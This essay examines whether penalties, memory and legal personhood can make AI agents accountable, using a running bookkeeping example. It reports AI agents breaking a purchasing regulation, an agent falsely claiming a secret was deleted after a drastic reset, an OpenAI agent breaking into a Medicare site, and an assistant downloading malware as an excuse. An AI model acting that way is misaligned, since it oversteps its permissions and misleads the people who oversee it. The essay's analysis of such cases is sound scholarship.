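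Now suppose that an agent knows the rule, but the 15-point penalty arrives a week after the violation. If someone deletes the instance before then, it gains 10 points and loses nothing. Let *s* be the probability that the instance is still running when the penalty arrives. Its expected loss is 15*s*, so the penalty outweighs the gain only if *s* is greater than two-thirds. A later instance could inherit the memory and receive the penalty instead, but that would deter the offender only if it cared about its successor, as in the case of the twins Anna and Betty.

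The example assumes that the agent cares about its points and adds them up correctly. Several experiments have tested how models respond to penalties, but some are better evidence of how models expect people to respond.

### Models that play people

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Law in Silico*, created 10,000 fictional people with different ages, incomes and backgrounds, and asked models what each would do when tempted to commit a crime. In one scenario, the character sees a designer bag in a shop window and can borrow money, steal the bag or walk away. The researchers varied the punishment the character expected, from no legal consequences to more than seven years in prison. With Qwen2.5-72B, the crime rate rose sharply when the character expected no consequences and fell as the expected punishment grew. No character stole the bag when the likely punishment was one to two years in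 prison.

This is what deterrence would look like, but the prompt told the model to simulate a person's decision. A model can predict that the fear of prison stops thieves without being afraid itself. Memory played no role either, because each character made a single decision and had no earlier punishment to remember.

In a smaller simulation, Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek's chat model to play a company and three workers in an isolated town over four months. The company aimed to maximise its profit. When new laws blocked one way of exploiting the workers, it looked for another that the law did not yet cover. Penalties changed the company's conduct, so Smart would have some reason to call them a success. But they did not make it more sensitive to the workers' interests, which is what Vargas and McGeer want from blame. The model was only playing the role the researchers gave it, though.

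Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, studied eight agents who ate out in groups and split the bill. Each agent could gain by ordering the expensive meal, because the others would pay part of it. Agents could then punish anyone who had ordered it. The researchers report that explicit punishment encouraged cooperation.

However, the researchers had written each agent's strategy into its prompt. One strategy was to order selfishly until someone punished the agent and then cooperate forever. An agent that reformed in this way was following its instructions, so it gives little evidence that punishment would have reformed an agent without them. Agents could also change strategy during the simulation, but a formula set the probability that an agent would copy a more successful agent. The results may be useful for studying how cooperation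 spreads through a population, but they do not show that a model learns from being punished.

### Agents that lose their own tokens

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, was also interested in whether models can stand in for human subjects. In this study, though, other players could take tokens from the models, which were not acting out a described character's reaction to a penalty.

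Four players received 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and decided how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to every player. The group earned the most if everyone contributed everything, but each player could earn more by keeping its own tokens and sharing in what the others contributed. In one version, players could also pay one token to take three from another player.

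Among people, the option to punish raises contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens. Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, and the option lowered final-round contributions in all six, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

The models may have responded to punishment. In three of the six model sizes, players who contributed more tended to receive more punishment, so a player that responded sensibly would have contributed less. The largest model was more inclined to punish low contributors, but its average final contribution still fell slightly, from 8.01 to 7.50 tokens. This is better evidence that punishment did not work, though it comes from one model.

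The players may also have had no record of being punished. The sample history in Teo's prompts lists past contributions and earnings but not punishments. If players in the punishment version saw the same kind of history, they would have had to infer from a drop in earnings that someone had penalised them. People learn more easily from a fine if they know that it was a fine and what it was for.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents played 15 rounds of a similar game. At the start of each round, every agent chose to join either a group whose members could reward and punish each other or a group whose members could not. The agents could see their own decisions, reasoning and results from the previous five rounds.

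Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average and chose the group with sanctions 99.6% of the time. It rarely punished other agents, giving about six punishments for every hundred rewards. In the human experiment on which the game was based, people punished more often than they rewarded. The punishments agents actually received therefore explain little of Llama's cooperation, although the possibility of punishment may have helped.

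By contrast, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, contributed only 5.4 tokens on average and joined the group with sanctions 28% of the time. One o1-mini agent began by joining this group and contributing 10 tokens. Other members punished it, and it finished the round with a loss of 10.71 tokens. In the second round it moved to the other group, contributed nothing and made a profit. In the third round it cited the earlier punishment as a reason to avoid the group with sanctions, and it was still doing so in the sixth.

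This is the clearest case in these studies of an agent using a record of its own punishment. The agent learned to avoid anyone who could punish it. The punishment would count as successful if success meant only a change in behaviour. To get the result they wanted, the other agents would have needed to stop this agent from leaving or give it a reason to stay.

By the tenth round, the punishment no longer appeared in the agent's five-round history, but the agent was still contributing nothing. The history included the agent's own recent reasoning, so it may have retained the lesson by restating it there. Or it may have continued simply because it could see that contributing nothing had earned high payoffs in recent rounds. Neither account is certain, because this was a single agent and models often construct explanations for what they have done.

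Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also tried weaker punishments and punishments that cost more to impose. o1-mini kept contributing little in both cases, though they ran each variation only once. The models in both games are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Fines for the company

The agents in these games had a score to protect, which few agents at work do. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve models in a more ordinary job, as a company's purchasing assistant recommending a supplier of toner cartridges. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800. The cheapest one with an environmental certificate charged $5,200 and took longer to deliver. The assistant's instructions mentioned a state regulation on certified suppliers, and the researchers varied the wording of the rule and the information about enforcement. They ran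 each combination 25 times.

The researchers compared three explanations of why people obey the law. According to deterrence theory, people obey when the expected penalty is greater than the gain. According to legitimacy theory, they obey because they accept the authority behind the rule. In a third theory, people learn from a law what others do and approve of. Across all the wordings and levels of enforcement, the most compliant model obeyed the regulation 89.5% of the time and the least compliant 43.5%. Each theory helped explain some of the results.

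GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick fit the legitimacy theory fairly well. When the prompt stated the rule as a command, they obeyed at least 90% of the time, regardless of the enforcement it described. Gemini 3 Flash behaved more as if it were weighing the costs. It always obeyed the command when the prompt mentioned no fine. It obeyed only 34% of the time when the prompt described an unlikely audit and a $2,400 fine, but 100% of the time when the audit was likely and the fine was $7,200.

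Okamoto and colleagues argue that ordinary deterrence theory cannot explain why a small fine would make an agent less likely to obey. They compare the effect to the result of a well-known study of daycare centres, where parents arrived late more often after the centres introduced a fine. The parents seemed to treat the fine as a price for being late.

There may be a simpler explanation. The prompt introduced the fine together with the news that an audit was unlikely, so a model that had assumed stricter enforcement might have lowered its estimate of the chance of being caught and decided that the risk was worth taking. On the researchers' estimate, the expected fine was only 0.2 × $2,400 = $480, while the company would save $2,400 by breaking the rule. The researchers could have told the explanations apart by mentioning the small fine without giving the chance of an audit.

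The regulation covered the company's purchases, so the company would have paid the fine, and the assistant had no money of its own to lose. The experiment therefore shows how agents weigh a legal risk to their employer against saving it money, but not whether they would respond in the same way to a sanction on themselves.

The assistants had no memory of earlier fines, but one result is still relevant to memory. The researchers told some assistants that another company had been fined. With a weak fine and neutral wording of the rule, this raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 12% to 80%. Since these agents had never been punished themselves, the accounting firm might get much of the benefit of a sanction by copying a record of it to agents that had done nothing wrong.

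Information about penalties was less effective when an employee was in a hurry. With a weak fine, neutral wording and a looming deadline, none of the twelve models obeyed the rule more than 9% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to follow the law regardless of what the user asked for, Qwen 3.5 Flash returned to full compliance, but DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at 0% and Gemini 3 Flash reached only 40%. Nobody has tested whether a memory of a past fine would work better than information about penalties when there is a deadline.

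A mild form of corrective feedback worked better. When an employee asked an assistant to double-check its choice, assistants that had obeyed the rule usually kept their answer, and many that had broken it switched to a certified supplier. GLM 4.7 Flash, however, was more likely to abandon a correct answer than a wrong one. The exchange lasted only two turns, so it is unclear whether an assistant that corrected itself would have chosen a certified supplier the next time.

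### Testing the effect of memory

None of these five studies compared agents that remembered a sanction with otherwise identical agents that did not. Teo gave all the agents a history, as did Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues wrote their agents' response to punishment into the prompts. The purchasing assistants and the 10,000 fictional people had no history of sanctions. Okamoto and colleagues suggest that a lasting memory of past enforcement might make compliance more durable, but they leave this to future research.

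A direct test could give four groups of agents, all running on the same model, the same opportunity to break a rule. The first group would know only the rule, and the second would also know the penalty. Agents in the third group would find a record of a penalty that another agent had received, and those in the fourth would find a record of a penalty they had received themselves. If the last two groups behaved alike, it would suggest that the agents were using the record as information about the risk, regardless of whose past it described.

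The researchers could then put the agents in a situation where no penalty was possible but the reason for the rule still applied. An agent that had only learned to avoid the penalty would have no reason to obey. If the agents with a record of their own penalty still obeyed more often than the others, that would be some evidence that the sanction had taught them more than to avoid the penalty. The researchers would also need to repeat the test with false records, because an agent that merely believed it had been penalized might obey just as often.

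## Does memory narrow the responsibility gap?

The bakery's owner has lost two years of invoices and wants someone to answer for it. She may not care whether sanctions work on AI agents. If the agent is not a fit target of blame, she will look for a person or company to blame instead, such as the bookkeeper, the accounting firm, the software company that rents out the agent or the company that trained the model. Each could truthfully say that they neither wanted nor expected the deletion. If that excuses all of them, there is a responsibility gap.

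Memory may help narrow the responsibility gap, since a record of what happened gives people something to trace. But memory also lets an agent change as it works, which makes its conduct harder to foresee.

### Matthias's argument

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in a 2004 paper, "The Responsibility Gap". He was writing about learning machines in general, long before today's language models. His argument runs roughly as follows:

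1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which means that she knows the relevant facts and can make the machine act differently.
2. Some machines go on learning after people start to use them, so their makers do not choose all the rules they follow.
3. The makers and users of such a machine cannot foresee everything it will do.
4. They therefore lack enough control over some of its acts.
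5. So no human is responsible for those acts.

Matthias thought that society could either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not bridge. His argument concerns acts that nobody could have foreseen even with proper care, so it does not excuse a company that sells a machine with a fault it should have found.

The step from 3 to 4 is doubtful. Someone who lets a large dog loose among sheep cannot foresee which sheep it will attack, but if it kills one she is to blame, because she could foresee that kind of harm. Likewise, nobody could have foreseen that the agent would delete a bakery's invoices on a particular Monday, but anyone who had read about PocketOS could have foreseen that an agent with permission to delete files might delete the wrong ones. That seems enough to blame a firm that gave the agent this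 permission and kept no backup.

Matthias therefore needs a case in which even the kind of harm was unforeseeable, or in which people foresaw it and took reasonable precautions. Suppose the firm does back up its ledgers every night, and the software company has tested the agent on thousands of ledgers without a wrongful deletion. The agent deletes the invoices anyway, and that night a rare fault destroys the backup. In this version, no human has done anything seriously wrong.

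### Weapons, retribution and four kinds of gap

Sparrow's paper on autonomous weapons describes a case with much higher stakes, in which a weapon that chooses its own targets deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could choose badly, and the commander who sent it did not choose the target. Sparrow thought it would be unfair to blame either for the machine's decision, and he did not think anyone could punish the machine. He concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

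Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act on their own decisions but are too young to be fully responsible for them. The comparison may weaken his argument, since most people would blame the adults who gave the children guns. They might similarly blame a commander who used an autonomous weapon, even if he could not have known whom it would kill.

In 2016, John Danaher identified a different problem he called the "retribution gap". When someone causes serious harm, people want to see the culprit punished. As robots cause more harm, people will want to punish the robots or the humans behind them, but often none of them will deserve it. Danaher worried that people might then punish scapegoats. Compensation would not remove the problem. In the careful version, even if the firm paid the bakery's owner for her entire loss, she might still want someone to suffer for it.

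Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that there are at least four gaps:

- A culpability gap exists when nobody deserves blame for a harm.
- A moral accountability gap exists when the people involved cannot explain what the system did or their own part in it.
- A public accountability gap exists when citizens cannot get such an explanation from public officials.
- An active responsibility gap exists when the people who design or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or are not motivated to fulfil it. For example, the firm might assume that the software company makes the backups, while the software company assumes that the firm does.

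A record of Monday's events would help most with the two accountability gaps, because they are about explanations. It would help less with culpability, because in the careful version even a perfect record would show only that everyone had been careful.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want to address all four gaps by keeping AI systems under "meaningful human control". One of their conditions is that people can trace what a system does to at least one human who understands its capabilities and her own responsibility for its effects. A record can help an investigator find such a person only if one exists.

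### Two philosophers who doubt the gap

In a 2021 paper, Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap, arguing that holding others responsible is a flexible practice that can extend to new kinds of technology. Even in the careful version, the bookkeeper can ask the agent for its reasons, correct it and take it off the bakery's account. Although the firm was not at fault, it can also tell the bakery's owner that it will put things right.

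This may not satisfy the owner if she wants someone to blame. A bus driver who hits a child through no fault of his own may feel that he should visit the family and apologise. People would think better of him for doing so, but not think he deserved blame. Similarly, the firm can take responsibility for dealing with the loss without being to blame for it. Tigard's view is therefore more convincing about moral accountability than about culpability.

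Peter Königs is more cautious. In 2022 he asked people who believe in responsibility gaps to explain when the gaps occur and why they matter. He argued that it is unclear which situations contain gaps, and he rejected two reasons to worry about them, one based on their supposed bad consequences and the other on the requirements of just war.

Both of his challenges have force in the bookkeeping case. The original version has no gap, because the firm was careless. The careful version creates one only by adding nightly backups, thorough testing and a rare fault, which makes it look much like an ordinary accident. If a burst pipe had ruined paper invoices in a well-kept office, the owner would have lost just as much and nobody would have been to blame, but few people would think this called for a new theory of responsibility.

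Unlike the pipe, the agent had an instruction and acted against it. This makes the deletion look like wrongdoing, so the owner may want retribution, which she would not want for a burst pipe. Firms also choose how much work to hand over to agents, and if they escaped blame whenever an agent surprised them, they would have a reason to hand over more. But a law that made firms pay even without fault could remove that incentive, so the incentive is a weak argument that someone must be to blame.

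In many cases someone was careless, but it is hard to find out who. Genuine culpability gaps are therefore probably rarer than Matthias's argument suggests.

### What stored experience does to control

An agent with a memory store fits Matthias's second premise even if its weights never change. Suppose in March the bookkeeping agent removed real duplicates from a florist's ledger, and the bookkeeper thanked it. The agent wrote a note that clients like to have duplicates removed. On Monday the software retrieved this note, and the model gave it priority over the instruction to delete nothing. The software company had tested the agent with an empty memory store, so its tests could not have revealed the problem.

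Tallam's experiment suggests that reinstalling the agent's original settings might not solve the problem either if the agent kept its memories. A company that restored only the settings might wrongly think it knew how the agent would behave.

Other people can also change what an agent remembers. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week exercise in which twenty researchers tried to find weaknesses in AI agents with email accounts and lasting memory. In one case, someone who did not own the agent planted in its memory a link to a "constitution" that outsiders could keep editing. Without being asked, the agent then shared the link with a second agent. The second agent's owner could hardly have foreseen that rules from this source would reach their agent.

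But investigators could also follow the stored link to the document and perhaps to whoever wrote it. The March note would similarly lead the firm back to the florist's job. Matthias was particularly concerned about neural networks, which store what they learn as numbers that people cannot easily interpret. A note in plain English is much easier to check, and the bookkeeper could have found and corrected it in April.

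Memory can make an agent's acts harder to foresee but easier to explain afterwards. The explanation doesn't make up for a lack of control at the time. If nobody had enough control over the agent on Monday, reading a record on Friday cannot change that. The deletion can be traced to a bookkeeper who thanked an agent for good work, which was a human choice but not a blameworthy one.

The record does affect who would be to blame next time. Once the firm knows that a word of thanks led the agent to delete the wrong invoices, it can no longer say that such a mistake was unforeseeable. If the firm leaves the note in place and the agent deletes another client's invoices, the firm will have a much weaker excuse.

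### A log that the agent cannot edit

The firm could trace the deletion even if the agent remembered nothing. The agent's software could send a copy of every event to an outside record-keeper as it happens. The record-keeper would store each entry with a short code calculated from the entry and the previous code. If someone later changed or removed an entry, the codes would no longer match. As long as the record-keeper kept its own copy of the codes, neither the agent nor the software company could remove the record of Monday's deletion without leaving evidence.

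To connect the deletion with the note from March, the log would need to contain everything in the context window when the model issued the deletion command, as well as the agent's commands. It should also show which model was running, what the agent had permission to do, and who had given it that permission.

With this information and access to the model, investigators could run the model again from the same point, with and without the note, which is impossible with a human suspect. Suppose the agent deleted the invoices in 60 of 100 runs with the note and 5 of 100 without it. The note would then have made a large difference, and nobody would have to ask the agent why it had acted. An agent with no memory store would be easier to investigate because there would be no old notes to consider.

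An agent's own memory is less secure. Shapira and colleagues report that their agents could change every file in their workspaces, including their memories and operating instructions. People could also talk an agent into changing its memory. After one agent published researchers' names without their consent, a researcher rejected each of its attempts to make amends as inadequate, and the agent responded with larger and larger concessions, including deleting memories. Someone might use the same tactic to hide their own part in a harm.

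Logs also have drawbacks, since one that includes every client's ledger is a privacy risk, and someone has to read it. An agent that remembered the deletion could, in principle, warn the bookkeeper on Tuesday, when there might still be time to recover the invoices. But a program that monitored the log could do this too, and would probably be more reliable, given how often agents misreport their own work.

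The agent's note matters most if nobody has kept a log, because it may then be the only evidence of what happened. A bookkeeper would be foolish to ignore it, but the lack of other evidence is a reason for the firm to start keeping logs rather than rely on the agent's memory.

### Where people put the blame

Danaher's gap depends partly on whom people want to punish. Experiments on blame therefore provide some evidence about it, although they cannot show who deserves blame.

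Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked 50 people in Britain and the United States about a user who tells an AI system to make money. The AI does so by hacking into bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's blame at 78.4 on average and the user's at 45. They also thought the AI was better able than the user to foresee the harm.

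Later studies with other participants changed who made which decision. The table gives average blame, rounded to whole numbers.

| What happened | Blame for the AI | Blame for the human |
|---|---|---|
| Human asks for money, AI decides to hack (first study) | 78 | 45 |
| Human orders the hacking, AI carries it out | 47 | 87 |
| AI decides to seek money and to hack | 73 | 49 |
| AI orders the hacking, human carries it out | 57 | 87 |
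| AI asks for money, human decides to hack | about 25 | 94 |

The participants blamed the AI heavily when it had chosen the crime, but blamed a human who made the same choice even more. They also blamed a human who carried out an AI's order far more than an AI that carried out a human's order. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see humans as freer to refuse.

In another study, they added a developer who had not tested whether the AI was safe. Participants held the developer strongly responsible for causing the harm. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed, but they judged the user more leniently, even though the user had now left the AI unsupervised. This suggests that people look for a human behind the AI to hold responsible, and may judge another human less harshly once they have found one.

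Even the description of the AI affected how much participants blamed the user. When the story divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, average blame for the user fell from about 50 to 28. The user had done the same thing in both versions, and participants rated each party separately, so blaming the AI's parts did not require them to blame the user less.

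In court, people cannot leave the blame with the AI, since it cannot be a defendant. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide the fault in two of four stories. In one story, which is similar to the bookkeeping case, the owner of an electronics store shares a web server with a restaurant owner and ignores two emails advising him to back up his data. The restaurant owner asks an AI to fix his slow website, without mentioning that the server is shared. The AI finds that the server is full and deletes old orders without asking. Most of them belong to the electronics store, which loses $100,000.

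The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. Of the 190 who passed a comprehension check on both of their stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. Whether they did so had little to do with how human they thought AI was. About two-thirds of participants gave the AI systems they used the lowest possible ratings for feeling pain and pleasure. Many people therefore seem willing to blame a machine that they do not think can suffer.

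The researchers then told the participants that the AI was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again. For one story, three people had originally assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One gave the AI's whole share to the company. Another divided it among the other three parties roughly in proportion to the fault they already had. The third gave 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user, so the company ended up with less fault than before.

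In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%), the victim or the user took on some of its share of the blame. That includes people who divided the AI's share in proportion, as the second participant did. When Nguyen and colleagues counted only shifts larger than a proportional division would produce, the figure was 26 of 95 (27%). The lower figure is better evidence that people were looking for a substitute for the AI, because someone who left the AI out of the calculation would also divide its share in proportion.

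Either way, this is a mild version of what Danaher feared, because some of the blame for what the machine did fell on the person it harmed. In the bookkeeping case, a jury might decide that the bakery owner should have kept copies of her invoices.

People may also blame AI systems that had nothing to do with a harm. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) reports two experiments, with 720 and 684 participants, about an assistant that deliberately downloads malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind with its work. In the first experiment, participants who read this story thought worse of other assistants of the same kind, whether the assistant was a human or a chatbot. In the second, the assistant had a name, and the researchers asked about AIs and humans in general. Participants thought worse of AIs in general after reading about the AI's misconduct, but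 not of humans in general after reading about the human's.

If people judge all AIs by what one of them did, a record that identifies the right agent may do little to protect the others. But none of these experiments varied what the AI remembered. Carro and Lagnado mention memory as a typical part of an AI agent, but leave it out when they divide their AI into two parts.

Researchers could test the effect of memory by telling participants the story of the lost data and changing only the ending. In one version the AI would recall the deletion, and in the other it would have no record of the event. Participants should rate each party separately, as in Carro and Lagnado's study. If the AI's memory led participants to blame it more and the humans less, that shift would worsen the retribution gap, because more of the blame would fall on something that may not deserve it.

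### An agent that reset its own email

The first case in *Agents of Chaos* involves a human request, an agent's mistake and a false report. A researcher, Natalie, emailed a made-up password to an agent, Ash, and asked it to keep the secret. Ash did not reveal the password but did reveal that there was a secret, so Natalie asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When she kept pressing, it suggested resetting its whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" solution. She approved this, and approved it again when Ash checked with her.

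Ash then carried out the reset and claimed that the secret was gone. But it had deleted only its local email setup, and the message was still in the mailbox on the email provider's website, where Ash's owner, Chris, could see it. Ash could no longer use its email, and Chris had to set it up again.

Shapira and colleagues ask whether the fault lies with Natalie, Ash, Chris, the developers who gave the agent such broad access to its computer, or the company that trained the model, but they do not try to settle the question. On Matthias's own test, though, a human seems to have had control over the reset. Natalie knew it was drastic and could have stopped it by saying no. In an ordinary office she would be an obvious person to blame, perhaps along with an owner who had let a stranger give his agent such orders. Here she has a good excuse, because the exercise was meant to find out what the agents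 would do.

Ash's own account did not help much. The next day, when Chris asked it to post a summary, it wrote on a social network for AI agents that "Nuclear options work". According to people outside the laboratory, another agent then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for deleting a password without authorisation. This was unfair to Ash, since Natalie had asked for the deletion and the email still existed. Another agent that stored this accusation would remember an offence that Ash did not commit.

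The evidence that corrected the story came from the mailbox, which Ash's reset had not touched, and from saved copies of the conversation. Both would have been available even if Ash had forgotten the whole incident.

### The Medicare files

In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was using internally broke into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents the government tabled in parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it was running without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried to get non-public data from another Australian agency and failed. It then got into the Medicare site, retrieved non-public data and read parts of the site's internal program files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had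 seen patient records or personal information.

OpenAI's security team had identified the break-in by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, the team emailed an address that the agency responsible for Medicare uses for security tips from the public. The agency's staff did not see the message until the following afternoon.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered for the company at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He began with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. He said OpenAI had delayed telling the Australians because it wanted to understand the facts first, and accepted that it should have told them sooner.

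There is no responsibility gap for the delay, because people at OpenAI knew about the break-in and chose to wait. The break-in itself is harder to judge. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says that its models acted in ways "they were not authorised to", but the company had chosen to run an agent with internet access and fewer safeguards than usual. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon told the hearing the company now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm sounds if they use the internet in ways they should not. If such an alarm had been in place in June, someone might have had time to stop the agent after its failed attempt at the first agency.

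Whether OpenAI was to blame for not having an alarm depends on what it knew, or should have known, by June. The company is now reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025. If it finds earlier break-ins, that will not prove that anyone at the company knew about them at the time, because the records may have gone unread, but it might suggest that OpenAI should have started looking sooner. The company can no longer claim that such behaviour is unforeseeable. It told the government of New South Wales about another incident within 48 hours.

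OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by searching its records, which would have worked equally well if the agent had remembered nothing. But Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, with help from its own AI models.

Australia's government has since accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident, including one to consider making companies report such incidents within a set time. It has not published the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), so Australians still lack part of the explanation that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the public is owed.

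Australia also depended on OpenAI for evidence against the company. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the break-in might never have come to light if the company had not sent its email. A tamper-resistant log held by an outside record-keeper would have made it harder for the company to keep quiet, provided that someone at the record-keeper was reading it.

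## Should the law hold the agent itself liable?

The bakery's owner can sue a person or a company over her lost invoices, but she cannot sue the agent that deleted them. A legislature could change this by making AI agents legal persons, which are entities that can hold legal rights and duties. It would not have to show that an agent deserves blame, since some existing legal persons are not expected to feel remorse.

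### Legal persons without minds

A corporation can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. It remains the same legal person even if its directors, employees and shareholders all change, and a court can hold it liable for an employee's wrongdoing without identifying the employee at fault. Its liability doesn't depend on memory either, since a company that has lost its records still owes its debts.

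Lawyers have never agreed on what a corporation is, and courts have managed without settling the matter. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, describes three main views of the corporation, as shorthand for a set of agreements among people, as a creation of the state, and as a real thing with interests of its own. Chesterman also separates two reasons for treating something as a legal person. Doing so may be useful, for example because it gives creditors someone to sue, or the entity may deserve it, as human beings do. If usefulness is enough, the law can decide whether to treat an AI agent as a person without deciding whether it can suffer or own its acts.

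Leibo and colleagues describe the arrest of ships, another possible precedent, as a way of personifying the vessel. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) disagree in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*. American courts have heard cases with names such as *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*, but the judges did not think the property had done anything wrong. Such a case lets a court decide what happens to property whose owner is absent or unknown, and the ruling binds everyone with an interest in it. Alexander and colleagues make a similar argument about rivers that have become legal persons. In their view the legal person is an organisation of humans with rights and duties concerning the river, and a parliament could abolish that organisation while the river remained.

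They seem right about the casks, which weakens the case for making AI agents legal persons. If a court can seize a ship without treating it as a person, it could presumably seize an agent's money in the same way. This would work only if the agent had money and the court could find it.

### A bundle that can be taken apart

Leibo and colleagues regard personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities. They borrow from the political economist Elinor Ostrom the idea that such bundles can be split up. For example, someone can have the right to use a piece of land but not to sell it. Similarly, a legislature could let an agent sign contracts and make it pay damages without giving it a vote or any protection against being switched off.

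Leibo and colleagues are most worried about agents without owners. Suppose someone builds an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, and the builder then dies. The agent keeps trading for years until it causes a serious loss, and the victim can find nobody to sue. The simplest solution would be to require every agent to have a human or corporate sponsor, but they doubt that this would be enough. Sponsors can die or hide behind shell companies, and those who can be found may argue that they neither controlled nor foresaw what the agent did.

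A legislature could deal with the last problem by rejecting that argument. It could also require whoever hosts an agent to shut it down when its sponsor disappears. The case for personhood is therefore strongest for agents that nobody can shut down, or that people depend on too much to want to shut down. Leibo and colleagues give the example of an agent that many people trust to settle a certain kind of dispute, and that keeps doing so after its owner dies.

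An agent is worth suing only if it has something to lose. In ancient Rome, a slave owner could set aside a fund, called a *peculium*, for a slave to do business with, and the owner was liable only up to the fund's value. Leibo and colleagues suggest similarly requiring agents to have registered money or insurance. A court could also cancel an agent's registration, after which law-abiding businesses would refuse to deal with it.

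But a sanctioned agent might copy itself and register again under another name, as some people close an indebted company and open a new one. This is harder for humans, who cannot easily replace their bodies or everyone who knows them. Leibo and colleagues describe two ways to make it harder for agents too. A registrar could give each agent a permanent identifier with money attached to it, so that starting again would be expensive. Or agents could need the approval of supervisors and other agents to operate, and those who gave it would share some of the consequences if the agent caused harm. A copy would then inherit its creator's bad reputation. The second method makes copying less useful, but an agent could lose work because of something another agent did.

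### An address and a memory

Locke's idea of a person and Leibo and colleagues' idea of an addressable agent are both meant to make sure that the consequences of an act reach the right target. For Locke, the target is whoever is conscious of the act as their own. Leibo and colleagues instead identify the target by an address that other people can look up, such as a registration number with a bank account attached.

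An agent can be legally liable without being responsible in Locke's sense, and vice versa. If the accounting firm wiped the bookkeeping agent's memory, the agent would keep its registration number and still owe the bakery money. An agent that remembered the deletion but ran on anonymous servers might be responsible in Locke's sense, if it were conscious, but no court could reach it.

An address also settles who owes the debt if the firm copies the agent's memory to ten instances. Only the registered agent owes the bakery anything, however many others have read the note. The result for the merger with the payroll agent is more surprising. When two companies merge, the resulting company normally takes on the debts of both. Locke's theory gave the same result for the merged agent, which seemed unfair for blame but seems much fairer for debts, because otherwise the creditors would lose their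 money through no fault of their own.

Leibo and colleagues think memory matters because people are more likely to form lasting relationships with agents that have it, but memory is not what makes an agent addressable. An addressable agent also need not be capable of happiness and misery, although Locke's person must be. Even if losing money doesn't change how the agent behaves, seizing the money will still compensate the victim.

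### The algorithmic corporation

*How to Count AIs* develops the comparison with companies into a detailed proposal. Its "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, is a company that humans own and AI agents run. Suppose the accounting firm sets one up to keep the bakery's books. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The firm registers the company and discloses that it is the owner. The company receives a unique number.
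2. The company holds assets in its own name, such as money and computing time. It can sign contracts, and others can sue it.
3. An AI agent receives a secret digital key and becomes the company's manager. It can give other agents narrower permissions. One might be able to read the ledger but not change it, and another to spend up to $100.
4. The company's agents attach a digital certificate to everything they do on its behalf, and a bank or client can check the certificate against a public register. An act with a valid certificate is the company's act, so the company cannot excuse itself by blaming a disobedient agent. Without a certificate, the company has legally done nothing.
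5. If an act causes a loss, the victim sues the company. Investigators can trace the certificate to the company and its human owner, who stands to lose whatever they have invested.

The paper bases responsibility on who held the key and how they delegated it, "not on contested theories of psychological continuity". If the manager erased its note about the deletion, the company would still be liable.

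The company is also supposed to make its agents easier to deter by giving them stable goals that a penalty can threaten. Almost any goal requires resources, and an AI agent cannot run without computing time. A manager that shares its key with an agent with different goals may lose everything the company owns, so the manager has a strong reason to give broad permissions only to agents that share its goals.

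In the paper's example, one agent wants to book a flight to Istanbul and another a flight to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul agent holds the key, it might at first let the other agent only look up the price of a car to the airport. It could grant more permissions as it came to trust the other agent. Some managers will trust the wrong agents, but their companies will waste money and fail. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect the surviving companies to behave like single agents with coherent goals and to take care to avoid paying damages.

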